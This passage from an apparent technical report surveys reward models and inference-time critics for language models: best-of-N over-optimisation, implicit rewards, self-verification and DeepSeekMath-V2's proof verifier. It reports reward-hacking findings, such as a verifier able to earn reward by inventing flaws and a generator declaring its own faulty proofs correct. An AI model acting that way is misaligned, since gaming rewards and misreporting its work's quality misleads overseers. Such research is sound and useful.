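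A provider has to choose one N that balances the two. Huang and colleagues proved that even the best N can leave a shortfall on the order of ε^(2/3). The best possible method has a shortfall on the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, C is 1, and we ignore constants, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001.

Their own method reaches the better rate by weighting answers more cautiously. Where π* multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/β), they use

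max{ 0, (r(y) − λ) / β }

with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers scoring below λ drop out. Above λ, the weight rises in a straight line and not exponentially, so a wildly inflated score has much less influence. The system draws a batch of answers to estimate λ, then accepts or rejects drafts at random in proportion to their weights. A separate constant, β, now controls the caution, so extra drafts can't push performance below a guaranteed level.

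In the experiments, the cautious method's advantage depended on how bad the reward model was. When the small model Phi-3-Mini solved GSM8K's mathematics problems with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Many of the other differences weren't statistically significant either. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β they found for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Few people would rerank that many drafts.

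Block, who worked on that paper, has since defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block measured success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than an ordinary one from the reference policy. They measured the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers wrongly. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the cautious method can be much worse than the alternative they propose.

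The two results don't contradict each other, because their measures weigh mistakes differently. Huang and colleagues' measure is sensitive to rare answers that the reward model badly misjudges, while a win rate counts even the worst answer as only one loss. Win rate seems more natural for general chat, where people can say which answer they prefer but not by how much. For the support desk, an unauthorised refund can cost far more than a clumsy apology, so the size of a mistake matters and the older result is more relevant.

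Sriraman and Block's guarantee is also weak for realistic reward models. Its term for reward errors is roughly the number of drafts times the rate of wrongly ranked pairs, so with 16 drafts the guarantee is nearly uninformative unless that rate is well below 1 in 16. InstructGPT's reward model failed to predict the preferences of labellers it wasn't trained on for about 30% of pairs. Much of that was disagreement among people, but the true error rate was probably still too high for the guarantee to be useful. Best-of-16 may still work well in practice, since the guarantee only bounds the worst case.

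According to both papers, drawing too many drafts leads to over-optimisation. To limit this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N drafts, ranking them and returning one at random from the top N/M. With 160 drafts and M = 16, the customer gets one of the ten best. No answer then becomes much more than 16 times as likely as it would be with a single draft, however many drafts the system writes. A provider could get similar protection with less compute by drawing only 16 drafts and returning the best, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

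### Marking down unfamiliar answers

These remedies limit how far selection can go, but they don't check whether a particular draft looks suspicious. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower a draft's score when it is unlike the answers that the policy usually writes. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. On familiar text the network's predictions are close, and on strange text they tend to be wrong. The system selects the draft with the highest value of

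adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the error takes about as much work as computing the score.

In one example, a problem about three people's laundry, the reward model gave the highest score out of 1,000 answers to a long, neatly numbered solution that was wrong. With the penalty, that solution ranked 996th. It also lacked the final line that the instructions required, so the penalty may have lowered its rank because of the format, not the arithmetic.

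Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder problem sets. The answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Problems | Reward model: best N, then 512 | With penalty: best N, then 512 | Penalty alone: best N, then 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
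| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the over-optimisation. The results were more worrying on BigBench-Hard, where the problems aren't mainly mathematical. The highest-scoring of 512 answers was almost never correct, and ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked far better. Prompt shift can therefore make a useful critic harmful, and the provider would see no sign of this in the scores.

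This was a small, general-purpose reward model scoring far more drafts than most products would use, so the collapse is probably near the extreme. A support desk could reduce the risk by reranking only the kinds of message on which it has tested the critic. Similarity to the critic's training data is also an imperfect guide, because an unusually good reply to an unusual complaint may differ from that data, while a refund promise may resemble it.

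### Good teachers and good rerankers

A reward model that trained the policy well may also be the wrong choice for ranking drafts, even when its scores are accurate. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that accuracy isn't enough for training. A policy-gradient update depends on the differences between scores. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer that the policy is likely to write, the updates are tiny, even if the order is perfect. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

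V^(−1/3)

where V is the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of ten. For best-of-N this spread is irrelevant, because only the order of the scores affects the choice.

Razin and colleagues' most extreme case compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. A policy can learn faster from the inaccurate model. For example, that model might score one excellent answer far above all the others and rank the rest in reverse. Reinforcement learning would gradually make the excellent answer common. If the same model were used to rerank 16 drafts, it would select the worst one whenever the excellent answer wasn't among them. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, but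 the researchers report experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters that support the general point. In some, training on a proxy reward with widely spread scores produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates one policy's answers may give almost equal scores to another's, so a provider that changes its base model may need a new reward model.

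RewardBench 2 also supports this view, since it makes a stronger claim for its benchmark as a guide to best-of-N than to PPO. A standard accuracy test is therefore a better guide when choosing a reranker than when choosing a teacher. The most useful test for a reranker is close to its actual job. The deployed policy writes 16 drafts for each of a set of real customer messages, and people judge whether the highest-scoring draft is better than one picked at random.

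## Whether the trained policy still holds the reward model's judgement

Mathematically, a perfectly trained policy and its reference policy together contain enough information to rank any two answers to a prompt as the reward model would. A developer could therefore argue that leaving the reward model out of the product loses nothing. In practice, getting that ranking requires a second model, and rewording the answers can change it. Some policies do judge answers well, but mostly because their developers trained them to judge.

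### Writing a good reply and recognising one

Suppose the internet provider's policy handles double charges well, and nearly all its replies apologise and ask for the invoice number. A supervisor wants to use it to compare two replies written by trainees. One promises an immediate refund in 15 fluent tokens. The other correctly asks for the invoice number, but is awkwardly worded and takes 60 tokens. The policy might give the first a log probability of −25 and the second −140, so ranking by log probability would put the unauthorised refund ahead by 115 nats.

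Training made good replies likely as a group, but the probability of one exact wording also depends on its length and style. The supervisor could instead measure how much training changed each reply's probability, or ask the policy which reply is better. These methods can rank the same replies differently, and researchers have tested all of them.

### The reward inside the probabilities

The optimum of the penalised training objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a constant Z for the prompt. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

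r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. For the four answers A to D in the earlier example, with β = 1, the implicit rewards are −1.55, −0.55, 0.45 and 1.45. Adding log Z, which is 1.55, recovers the original scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

However, the formula is exact only at the optimum, and real training stops short of it. The ratio therefore shows how training changed the policy, which can differ from the score the reward model would have given.

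DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, uses the same formula in reverse. It puts the implicit reward where the reward model's score would normally go in the preference loss. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, that gives

loss = −log σ( β log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

A DPO pipeline never builds a separate reward model, so the implicit reward is the only scorer it produces.

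Computing the implicit reward requires the reference policy's probability for the same answer. Products normally include only the trained policy, because the reference policy is not otherwise needed after training. For the largest InstructGPT, keeping the reference policy would have meant serving a second model with 175 billion parameters, whereas the separate reward model had 6 billion.

Yuan and colleagues timed scorers of about 8 billion parameters. Scoring took twice as long with an implicit reward as with an ordinary reward model, because two models had to process every answer. This increased the total time for best-of-N by half when the generator had 7 billion parameters, but by only a tenth when it had 70 billion.

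They also found that they could sometimes leave out the reference policy. They trained their scorer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and selecting by its probabilities alone picked correct mathematics solutions about as often as selecting by the ratio. But the Instruct model could already do much of this before they trained it as a scorer. Across their three generators, a single answer was correct 39.1% of the time on average. Selecting by the untrained model's probabilities raised this to 45.8%, and selecting by the trained implicit reward raised it to 50.4%.

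### Ranking answers with the policy alone

Without the reference policy, we can compare only the probabilities that the trained policy gives the two answers. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. They tested four open models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT, on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most accuracies were below 60%, and guessing would get 50%.

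On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, the four models scored only 40% to 42%. Length probably explains much of the shortfall, since the answers people prefer tend to be longer and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Adjusting for length raised the scores to 53% or 54%. But it isn't clear how to generate text from length-adjusted probabilities, so they don't show what the policy would write.

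Low ranking accuracy might be harmless if the training objective never asked for a correct ranking. To check, Chen and colleagues calculated what a perfectly trained policy would achieve. If a fraction α of people prefer y_w to y_l, such a policy satisfies

π*(y_w) / π*(y_l) = [ π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l) ] × [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

A strong preference overrides the reference policy's ordering of two responses, but a weak one may not. With β = 0.1, a 60% majority can overturn a lead of at most 4 nats. The researchers calculated the ideal accuracy for a range of β and took the median for each model. On AlpacaFarm, the medians ranged from 73% to 99%, and the real models' accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points lower. The ideal is probably somewhat too high, because a unanimous vote counts as near-certainty in the formula even when only a few people judged the pair.

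The DPO loss helps to explain the gap. It depends on how far training has moved the two probabilities apart since the reference policy, whichever of them is higher. Let c be the reference policy's lead for the rejected answer, in nats. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to

−log σ(βc)

Training starts at a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the worse reply starts 2 nats ahead in log-probability, its lead disappears when the loss reaches 0.60, which is easy to reach. Removing a lead of 20 nats requires a loss of 0.13, and removing one of 50 nats requires 0.007. Two support replies of different lengths can easily be 50 nats apart, as the trainees' replies were, so the loss can fall a long way while the worse reply stays more probable.

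Chen and colleagues confirmed this by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dialogue dataset. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had flipped to the correct order by the time the validation loss was lowest. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. More pairs flipped later, but by then the model was overfitting.

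Early in a DPO run, the policy's ranking accuracy rose together with its win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

The policy may still hold the reward model's judgement despite these results. Its implicit reward can rank two answers correctly even when its probabilities put them in the wrong order, as with C and D in the four-answer example. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction but consider ranking by probability more important in practice, because the policy's probabilities determine what it writes. For a provider that has kept only the policy, the result means that the policy's probabilities are a poor substitute for the reward model.

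### What happens when someone rewords the answer

Keeping the reference policy solves only part of the problem. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and loss. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one uses the ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to the answer.

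In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with various statements. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, which means they almost always preferred the answers that disagreed.

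Training a policy on a preferred answer can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of that answer, and training it against a rejected answer can raise the implicit reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one. This happens because the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position add up to 1, so making one token more likely takes probability from others, including synonyms. For example, a policy that has learned to avoid "we will refund you today" could end up with a higher implicit reward for "the money will be back by Friday". An explicit reward model is less likely to make this mistake because the two sentences have similar internal representations.

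Razin and colleagues also proved a simple version of the result, assuming one-token answers and internal representations that stay fixed during training. Under these assumptions, an implicit reward model gets exactly 50% accuracy on tokens it never saw in training, however long it trains, while an explicit one can do better if the representations are informative.

The difference was less extreme on real preference data. The team trained six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons. The explicit reward models were more often accurate on ordinary test answers and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. But on mathematics and code, the implicit reward models did as well or better. A policy's implicit reward can therefore be useful, though a support desk would probably notice its weakness with reworded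 answers, since customers and agents express the same thing in many ways.

A policy can learn to score answers without being able to write good ones, so having to do both probably doesn't explain this weakness. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it produced no correct routes when asked to generate them.

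Their theory explains how this is possible. The implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ without the total probability of correct answers rising by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). When δ = β, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference policy finds a correct route once in a billion attempts, the trained model could judge routes perfectly and still need several hundred million attempts to write one.

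### Asking the policy for a verdict

To find out whether a reply is good, a supervisor would probably ask the assistant rather than look at its probabilities. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to write better answers also improves its stated judgements of answers. They used three Qwen2.5 models and a set of mathematics problems. The reward came from a program that checked final answers, not from a learned model of human preferences.

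In generation training, the model earned a reward for solving problems. In verification training, it wrote solutions, the program labelled them, and the model earned a reward only for correctly classifying each one as right or wrong. The team selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions so that the model couldn't score well by always giving the same verdict. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same problem and needs no value model.

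The table shows how often each model correctly judged solutions by a different model, and its average accuracy in solving problems from six benchmarks.

| Model | Judging: before training | Judging: after generation training | Judging: after verification training | Solving: after generation training | Solving: after verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
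| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Generation training hardly changed the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in verification. Their largest model fits this less well, since it gained 4.4 points from generation training and 5.0 from verification training. Perhaps larger models transfer more of what they learn, but three models from one family, all small by current standards, are too little evidence to tell.

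More surprisingly, models trained only to judge solutions were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote less: the 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem after verification training, compared with 4,458 after generation training. Chen and colleagues think the models had learned to notice their own mistakes while working and so made fewer pointless checks. To test this, they gave models partial solutions with errors inserted. The verification-trained model recovered much more often than the original model, while generation training brought little improvement.

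The researchers also tested the models as their own critics. The 1.5B model wrote many solutions to each problem and judged them, and the researchers combined its verdicts with a majority vote over the final answers. Compared with the vote alone, adding the verdicts raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.2 points after verification training but lowered it by 1.2 points after generation training.

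Training a model to judge solutions doesn't always make it better at producing them. Yuan and colleagues found that their best implicit reward model, trained with DPO, solved 25.8% of MATH500 problems, down from 45.2% before training. They had trained it to assign better probabilities to fixed solutions, whereas the Qwen models were trained to work through a solution and give a verdict. That difference may explain the opposite results, although neither study tested it.

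### One set of weights for writing and judging

A developer who wants both abilities without a second model can train one model for both tasks. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, call their version RL^V. During ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, the policy writes solutions and a program marks them right or wrong. RL^V uses the same marked solutions a second time, to train the same model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. The combined objective is

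J = J_RL + λ J_verify

where λ sets how much the verification task counts. In the product, the model writes several solutions, reads each one back, and uses its probability of answering "Yes" as the score. Sareen and colleagues usually got the best results from weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

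Their experiments give direct evidence on whether ordinary training leaves a model able to judge solutions. With λ at its lowest setting, the model judged about 50% of solutions correctly on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong ones, which is no better than guessing. Raising λ increased this to about 80%, comparable to a separate verifier trained on the same solutions.

Combining the two tasks can greatly reduce problem-solving or barely harm it, depending on details such as the training algorithm. With GRPO, raising λ cut the share of problems solved in one attempt from about 54% to about 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, which uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline, problem-solving was best at around λ = 1, where the judge was already good.

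Sareen and colleagues report a gain of over 20% on the MATH benchmark from sampling many solutions in parallel, but RL^V's gain over its base method was 4% at 512 samples on MATH500. The larger figure probably includes the benefit of drawing many samples, which the base method also gets. The 4% is a better estimate of what verification training adds, since the base method there also judged its own solutions, but without being trained to do so. RL^V also matched its base method with 8 to 32 times fewer samples.

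Using the same weights to write and score responses avoids serving a second model, but the provider still has to generate several drafts and run the model again over each one.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to assess its own proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, took the idea much further at the company DeepSeek. They wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A program can't check such a proof by comparing its final answer with a known one, and even a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. They therefore began by training a model to judge proofs.

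The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The team then trained a verifier to describe a proof's faults in writing and score it. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians', provided its output followed the required format.

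The verifier could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier on expert ratings of the analyses. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy, though the meta-verifier itself supplied those ratings.

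The team next trained a proof generator, starting from the verifier's weights and using the verifier as the reward model. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes. They responded by making the generator write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarding both parts:

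R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment)

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if the generator identifies the flaw and scores the proof 0, but nothing if it gives the proof full marks. The generator is therefore rewarded more for admitting a flawed proof than for claiming it is correct, and much more for solving the problem.

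As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The team had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to discard invented faults. A proof got a low score if enough valid analyses agreed on that score, and a 1 if none identified a genuine fault. The team sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this procedure entirely replaced human labelling, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

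At inference, the finished model both writes proofs and judges them. In the simpler mode, it writes a proof with a self-assessment, rereads both and tries to fix the faults, until it gives itself full marks or has made eight attempts. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It keeps the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a revised proof for each pair. The cycle stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 analyses.

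DeepSeekMath-V2 fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the final proofs. The model's policy does contain a useful judge, but Shao and colleagues trained that judge with expert labels, rewarded the generator for using it well, and kept it running at inference. As this report uses the term, the model has an inference-time critic that shares the policy's weights.

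### Shared blind spots

A model that judges its own work may miss the mistakes it is most likely to make. Suppose 5% of the policy's drafts contain a serious error. If a critic misses a fifth of these, 1% of all drafts get through with a serious error. If the critic shares the policy's misunderstandings and misses four fifths, 4% do.

Repeated checks help only with some of these misses. If a model overlooks a given fault half the time at random, 64 independent checks will almost certainly find it. But if the model consistently classifies a false theorem as true, all 64 checks may approve a proof that relies on it.

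DeepSeek's untrained generator approved its own faulty work, although a verifier built from closely related weights found the faults easily. The generator may therefore have had most of the necessary knowledge without applying it to its own work. Training with a reward for accurate self-assessment can correct that. The competition results are also reassuring, because experts generally gave good marks to proofs that had passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues' charts of progress through repeated self-correction are weaker evidence, because the scores come from their own verifier, which could miss the same faults as the generator.

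To measure the problem properly, researchers would need to compare how often a model misses its own mistakes with how often it misses equally subtle mistakes made by an unrelated model. The experiments on RL^V and DeepSeekMath-V2 had other aims.

For the support desk, the right fix depends on why the policy promises refunds. If it does so because it hasn't been shown the refund rules, it will probably also approve the promise when asked to check it. The provider can fix that without a second model by including the rules in the checking request. If the policy promises refunds because the reward model scored such promises highly, and the provider then uses the reward model's scores to train the policy as a judge, the judge will learn to score them highly too. Correcting that takes labels from someone who knows that the assistant can't grant refunds.

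## What is lost when no critic checks outputs at deployment

If the internet provider deploys only its policy, no critic compares alternative replies before one reaches the customer, or gives a reply a score that could send it to a human agent. The company's standards are fixed in the policy's weights, so changing them may take another training run. If the policy responds badly to a new kind of complaint, the provider finds out when customers object. Some of these losses are much larger than others, and a critic isn't always the cheapest remedy.

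### Searching for the next token

A value model lets the system choose while it is still writing, whereas reranking chooses among finished replies. Liu and colleagues, who had pointed out that developers usually discard the value model after PPO, built a decoding method around it called PPO-MCTS. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which helped DeepMind's AlphaGo programs choose moves.

To choose one token, the system builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating a simulation S times:

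1. Start from the text so far and follow the tree to a continuation that the search hasn't explored yet. At each fork, take the token a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)).
2. Add the policy's k most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. Use the value model to estimate the reward of an answer that continues from this point.
4. Average this estimate into Q for every token on the path, and add one to the visit counts.

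s is the text at the fork, and s′ is the same text with a added. Q is the average estimate for continuations that start with a, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. N counts visits, p is the policy's probability and c is a constant. The second term is large for tokens that have high probability under the policy but few visits. After the last simulation, the system picks a token according to how often the search visited each candidate, then searches again for the next token.

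Standard Monte Carlo tree search gives every new branch a value estimate (Q) of zero. With PPO the estimates can be in the tens, so untried tokens score far below tried ones and the search hardly explores. Liu and colleagues started each new branch at its parent's estimate, which raised the best success rate on their main task from about 80% to 87%.

### What the search gained and what it cost

The main task was to continue a gloomy passage in a positive tone, or a cheerful one in a negative tone, for up to 20 tokens. The policy was GPT-2 Large, trained with PPO against a sentiment classifier. With 50 simulations per token, the share of continuations in the requested tone rose from 52% to 87% for positive and from 65% to 91% for negative.

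The table compares several ways of generating positive continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a lower figure suggests more natural writing.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One sample from the policy | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
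| Search guided by the reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| One sample after ten times as much PPO | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| Search guided by the value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |

The value model was useless for reranking, probably because PPO trains it on unfinished text and never requires its estimate for a finished answer to match the reward. The reward model was a good reranker but guided the search less well than the value model did. A provider that keeps an evaluator therefore needs the reward model for reranking and the value model for guiding search.

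Ten times as much training almost matched the search on sentiment, though the text became less natural. The search still helped after this extra training, raising the rate to 96%.

Human judges saw a smaller improvement than the classifier did, finding the searched text more positive in 49% of comparisons and the ordinary sample more positive in 27%. The search had raised the score partly by producing text that strayed from the prompt. For positive continuations, judges found the searched text more relevant in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary sample more relevant in 44%. For negative continuations, the figures were 30% and 50%.

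On a second task, avoiding toxic continuations, 20 simulations per token lowered the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 samples by 34%, compared with 5% for best-of-20 with the value model.

The dialogue task is the closest to support-desk work. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to be helpful and harmless, then ran 20 search simulations per token. The human win rate rose by 5 points, but the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75. It fell to 1.70 when the reward model guided the search instead of the value model.

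Each simulation runs both the policy and the value model, so by a simple estimate the search makes generation 2S times slower, or 40 times slower in the dialogue task. Reusing parts of the tree for the next token reduces this somewhat. The system can still stream its reply, but a policy that writes 25 tokens a second would slow to less than one, and a 200-token reply would take more than five minutes. At 40g per message, the search would also need more than twice as much compute as best-of-16, which seems too much for a gain of 5 points in win rate.

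In the sentiment task, search with only 10 simulations per token still reached 79%, which is most of the gain for a fifth of the computation. The sentiment and dialogue policies had received only 100 and 50 steps of PPO, respectively, so longer training might have produced some of the gain that came from search.

### Training a policy to be reranked

The value of choosing among drafts also depends on how the developer trained the policy. Suppose people rate support replies out of ten. Policy A's replies always score 6. Policy B's score 9 three times in ten and 3 otherwise, for an average of 4.8. Training that rewards single drafts favours A. But if an accurate critic picks the best of 16 drafts, B's reply scores 9 for 99.7% of messages, while A's still scores 6.

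Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, measured this effect on programming problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the fraction of tests each program passed as the reward. On held-out problems, the share solved in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Training had made the model more confident and its programs more alike, so some correct solutions that were already rare had almost disappeared.

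If the provider knows that it will rerank, it can train for that. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replaced the usual objective with

W_N(π, π_ref) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where W_N is the probability that the best of N drafts from the policy outscores the best of N drafts from the reference policy. They proved that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem if the developer transforms the reward first. The right reward for an answer is the amount by which the reranked win rate would rise if the policy wrote that answer slightly more often.

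For best-of-N, we can write this in terms of u, the answer's quantile among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Let F(u) be the probability that a draft from the trained policy falls below that quantile. The transformed reward then rises with u at the rate

N² × F(u)^(N−1) × u^(N−1)

The factor F(u)^(N−1) is the probability that all the policy's other drafts are worse. It appears because improving a draft changes the result only if the reranker selects that draft. The factor u^(N−1), multiplied by one factor of N, measures how likely the opponent's best draft is to fall at quantile u, where a small improvement turns a loss into a win.

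At the start of training F(u) = u, so with N = 4 the rate is 16u⁶. A small improvement to a draft at quantile 0.95 is then worth 47 times as much as the same improvement at 0.5. With N = 1 the two are worth the same. The log-quantile reward in BOND instead mostly discourages bad answers, which suits a product that generates one draft and sends it, because there is no reranker to discard those answers.

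F changes as the policy learns, so the exact reward has to be computed iteratively. Balashankar and colleagues found that the simple function e^(10u) does almost as well for N = 4. Their practical method scores 100 reference answers per training prompt to estimate quantiles, applies the function and runs PPO. With 100 samples, there is a 95% probability that all the quantile estimates are within about 0.14 of their true values, so the estimates are fairly rough.

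The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, with a larger model as the judge. At N = 4, the method raised the best-of-N win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness dataset and up to 8% on Reddit summaries, compared with the best competing method. Policies trained with the functions for N = 2 and N = 4 also outperformed the competing methods at N = 32, so the provider doesn't need to know the exact number of drafts in advance.

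Bagirov and colleagues used a similar approach for code. Their objective, max@k, is the expected highest reward among k samples. They estimate each sample's contribution by adding up the highest reward in every group of k samples that contains it. Suppose k = 2 and four programs pass 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the tests. Dividing each program's sum by six, the number of possible pairs, gives credits of 0.33, 0.33, 0.37 and 0.50. The second-worst program gets no more credit than the worst because neither raises the maximum of a pair that includes one of the two better programs.

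The average highest reward among 128 attempts rose from 0.710 to 0.718 on the held-out problems and from 0.619 to 0.710 on a set of basic Python tasks. The first gain is tiny, but all four rival methods ended below the untrained model on those problems. Single-attempt performance on the held-out problems also improved, from 0.317 to 0.370, so the policy was still usable without a reranker.

These gains are modest, and the programming results assume that tests reliably identify the best attempt. Still, they mean that experiments somewhat understate a critic's potential contribution when they add it to a policy trained for single drafts. A developer who decides before training begins to discard the reward model will also produce a policy that makes the reward model look less useful.

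### Answers too weak to send

A provider that scores every reply can withhold even its best draft if the score is too low. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested this at DeepMind in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, answers factual questions and quotes a web page as evidence. For each question, the system finds pages through Google Search, drafts several answers and selects the one that the reward model scores highest. If that score is below a threshold, which the developers can set after training, the system declines to answer.

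People counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation supported it. On short factual questions, 80% of GopherCite's answers were good when it attempted every question, and 90% were good when it declined just under a third of them. On questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which WebGPT also used, declining some questions raised the share of good answers from 67% to 80%.

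The system also withheld good answers, which these percentages don't show. If it declined exactly a third of the questions, it withheld about 13 of the 20 bad answers and about 20 good ones out of 100 short factual questions. Out of 100 Reddit questions, it withheld about 20 of the 33 bad answers and 14 good ones.

For the support desk, declining means passing the message to a human agent. Suppose each bad reply costs 20 dollars and each human reply costs 4. At the first set of rates, the provider spends 133 dollars on human replies per 100 messages and avoids 267 dollars of mistakes. If a human reply cost 10 dollars, declining would lose money at the first set of rates, because the provider would spend 333 dollars to avoid the same 267 dollars of mistakes. It would still save money at the second set, where it avoids 393 dollars of mistakes.

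A threshold works only if a given score means roughly the same thing for every prompt, which the usual training loss doesn't guarantee. Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts. How an answer's score related to its rank varied considerably between prompts, so the same score could mark a strong answer to one prompt and an ordinary answer to another.

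Replacing scores with quantiles fixes this for training but makes abstention harder, because the best of 16 drafts nearly always has a high quantile, even when all 16 are wrong. A provider that wants its model to abstain needs a score with an absolute meaning. GopherCite's reward model learned both to predict preferences and to classify whether answers were plausible and supported, which may help explain why its abstention threshold worked.

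Google's dialogue model used absolute ratings throughout. *LaMDA* (2022) describes how crowdworkers marked individual responses as safe or unsafe, and as sensible, specific and interesting or not. The model learned to predict these ratings for its own candidate responses. It had already processed the conversation and the response when it wrote them, so each rating required only a few more tokens. The safety filter mentioned earlier removed some candidates, and the system ranked the rest by

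3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

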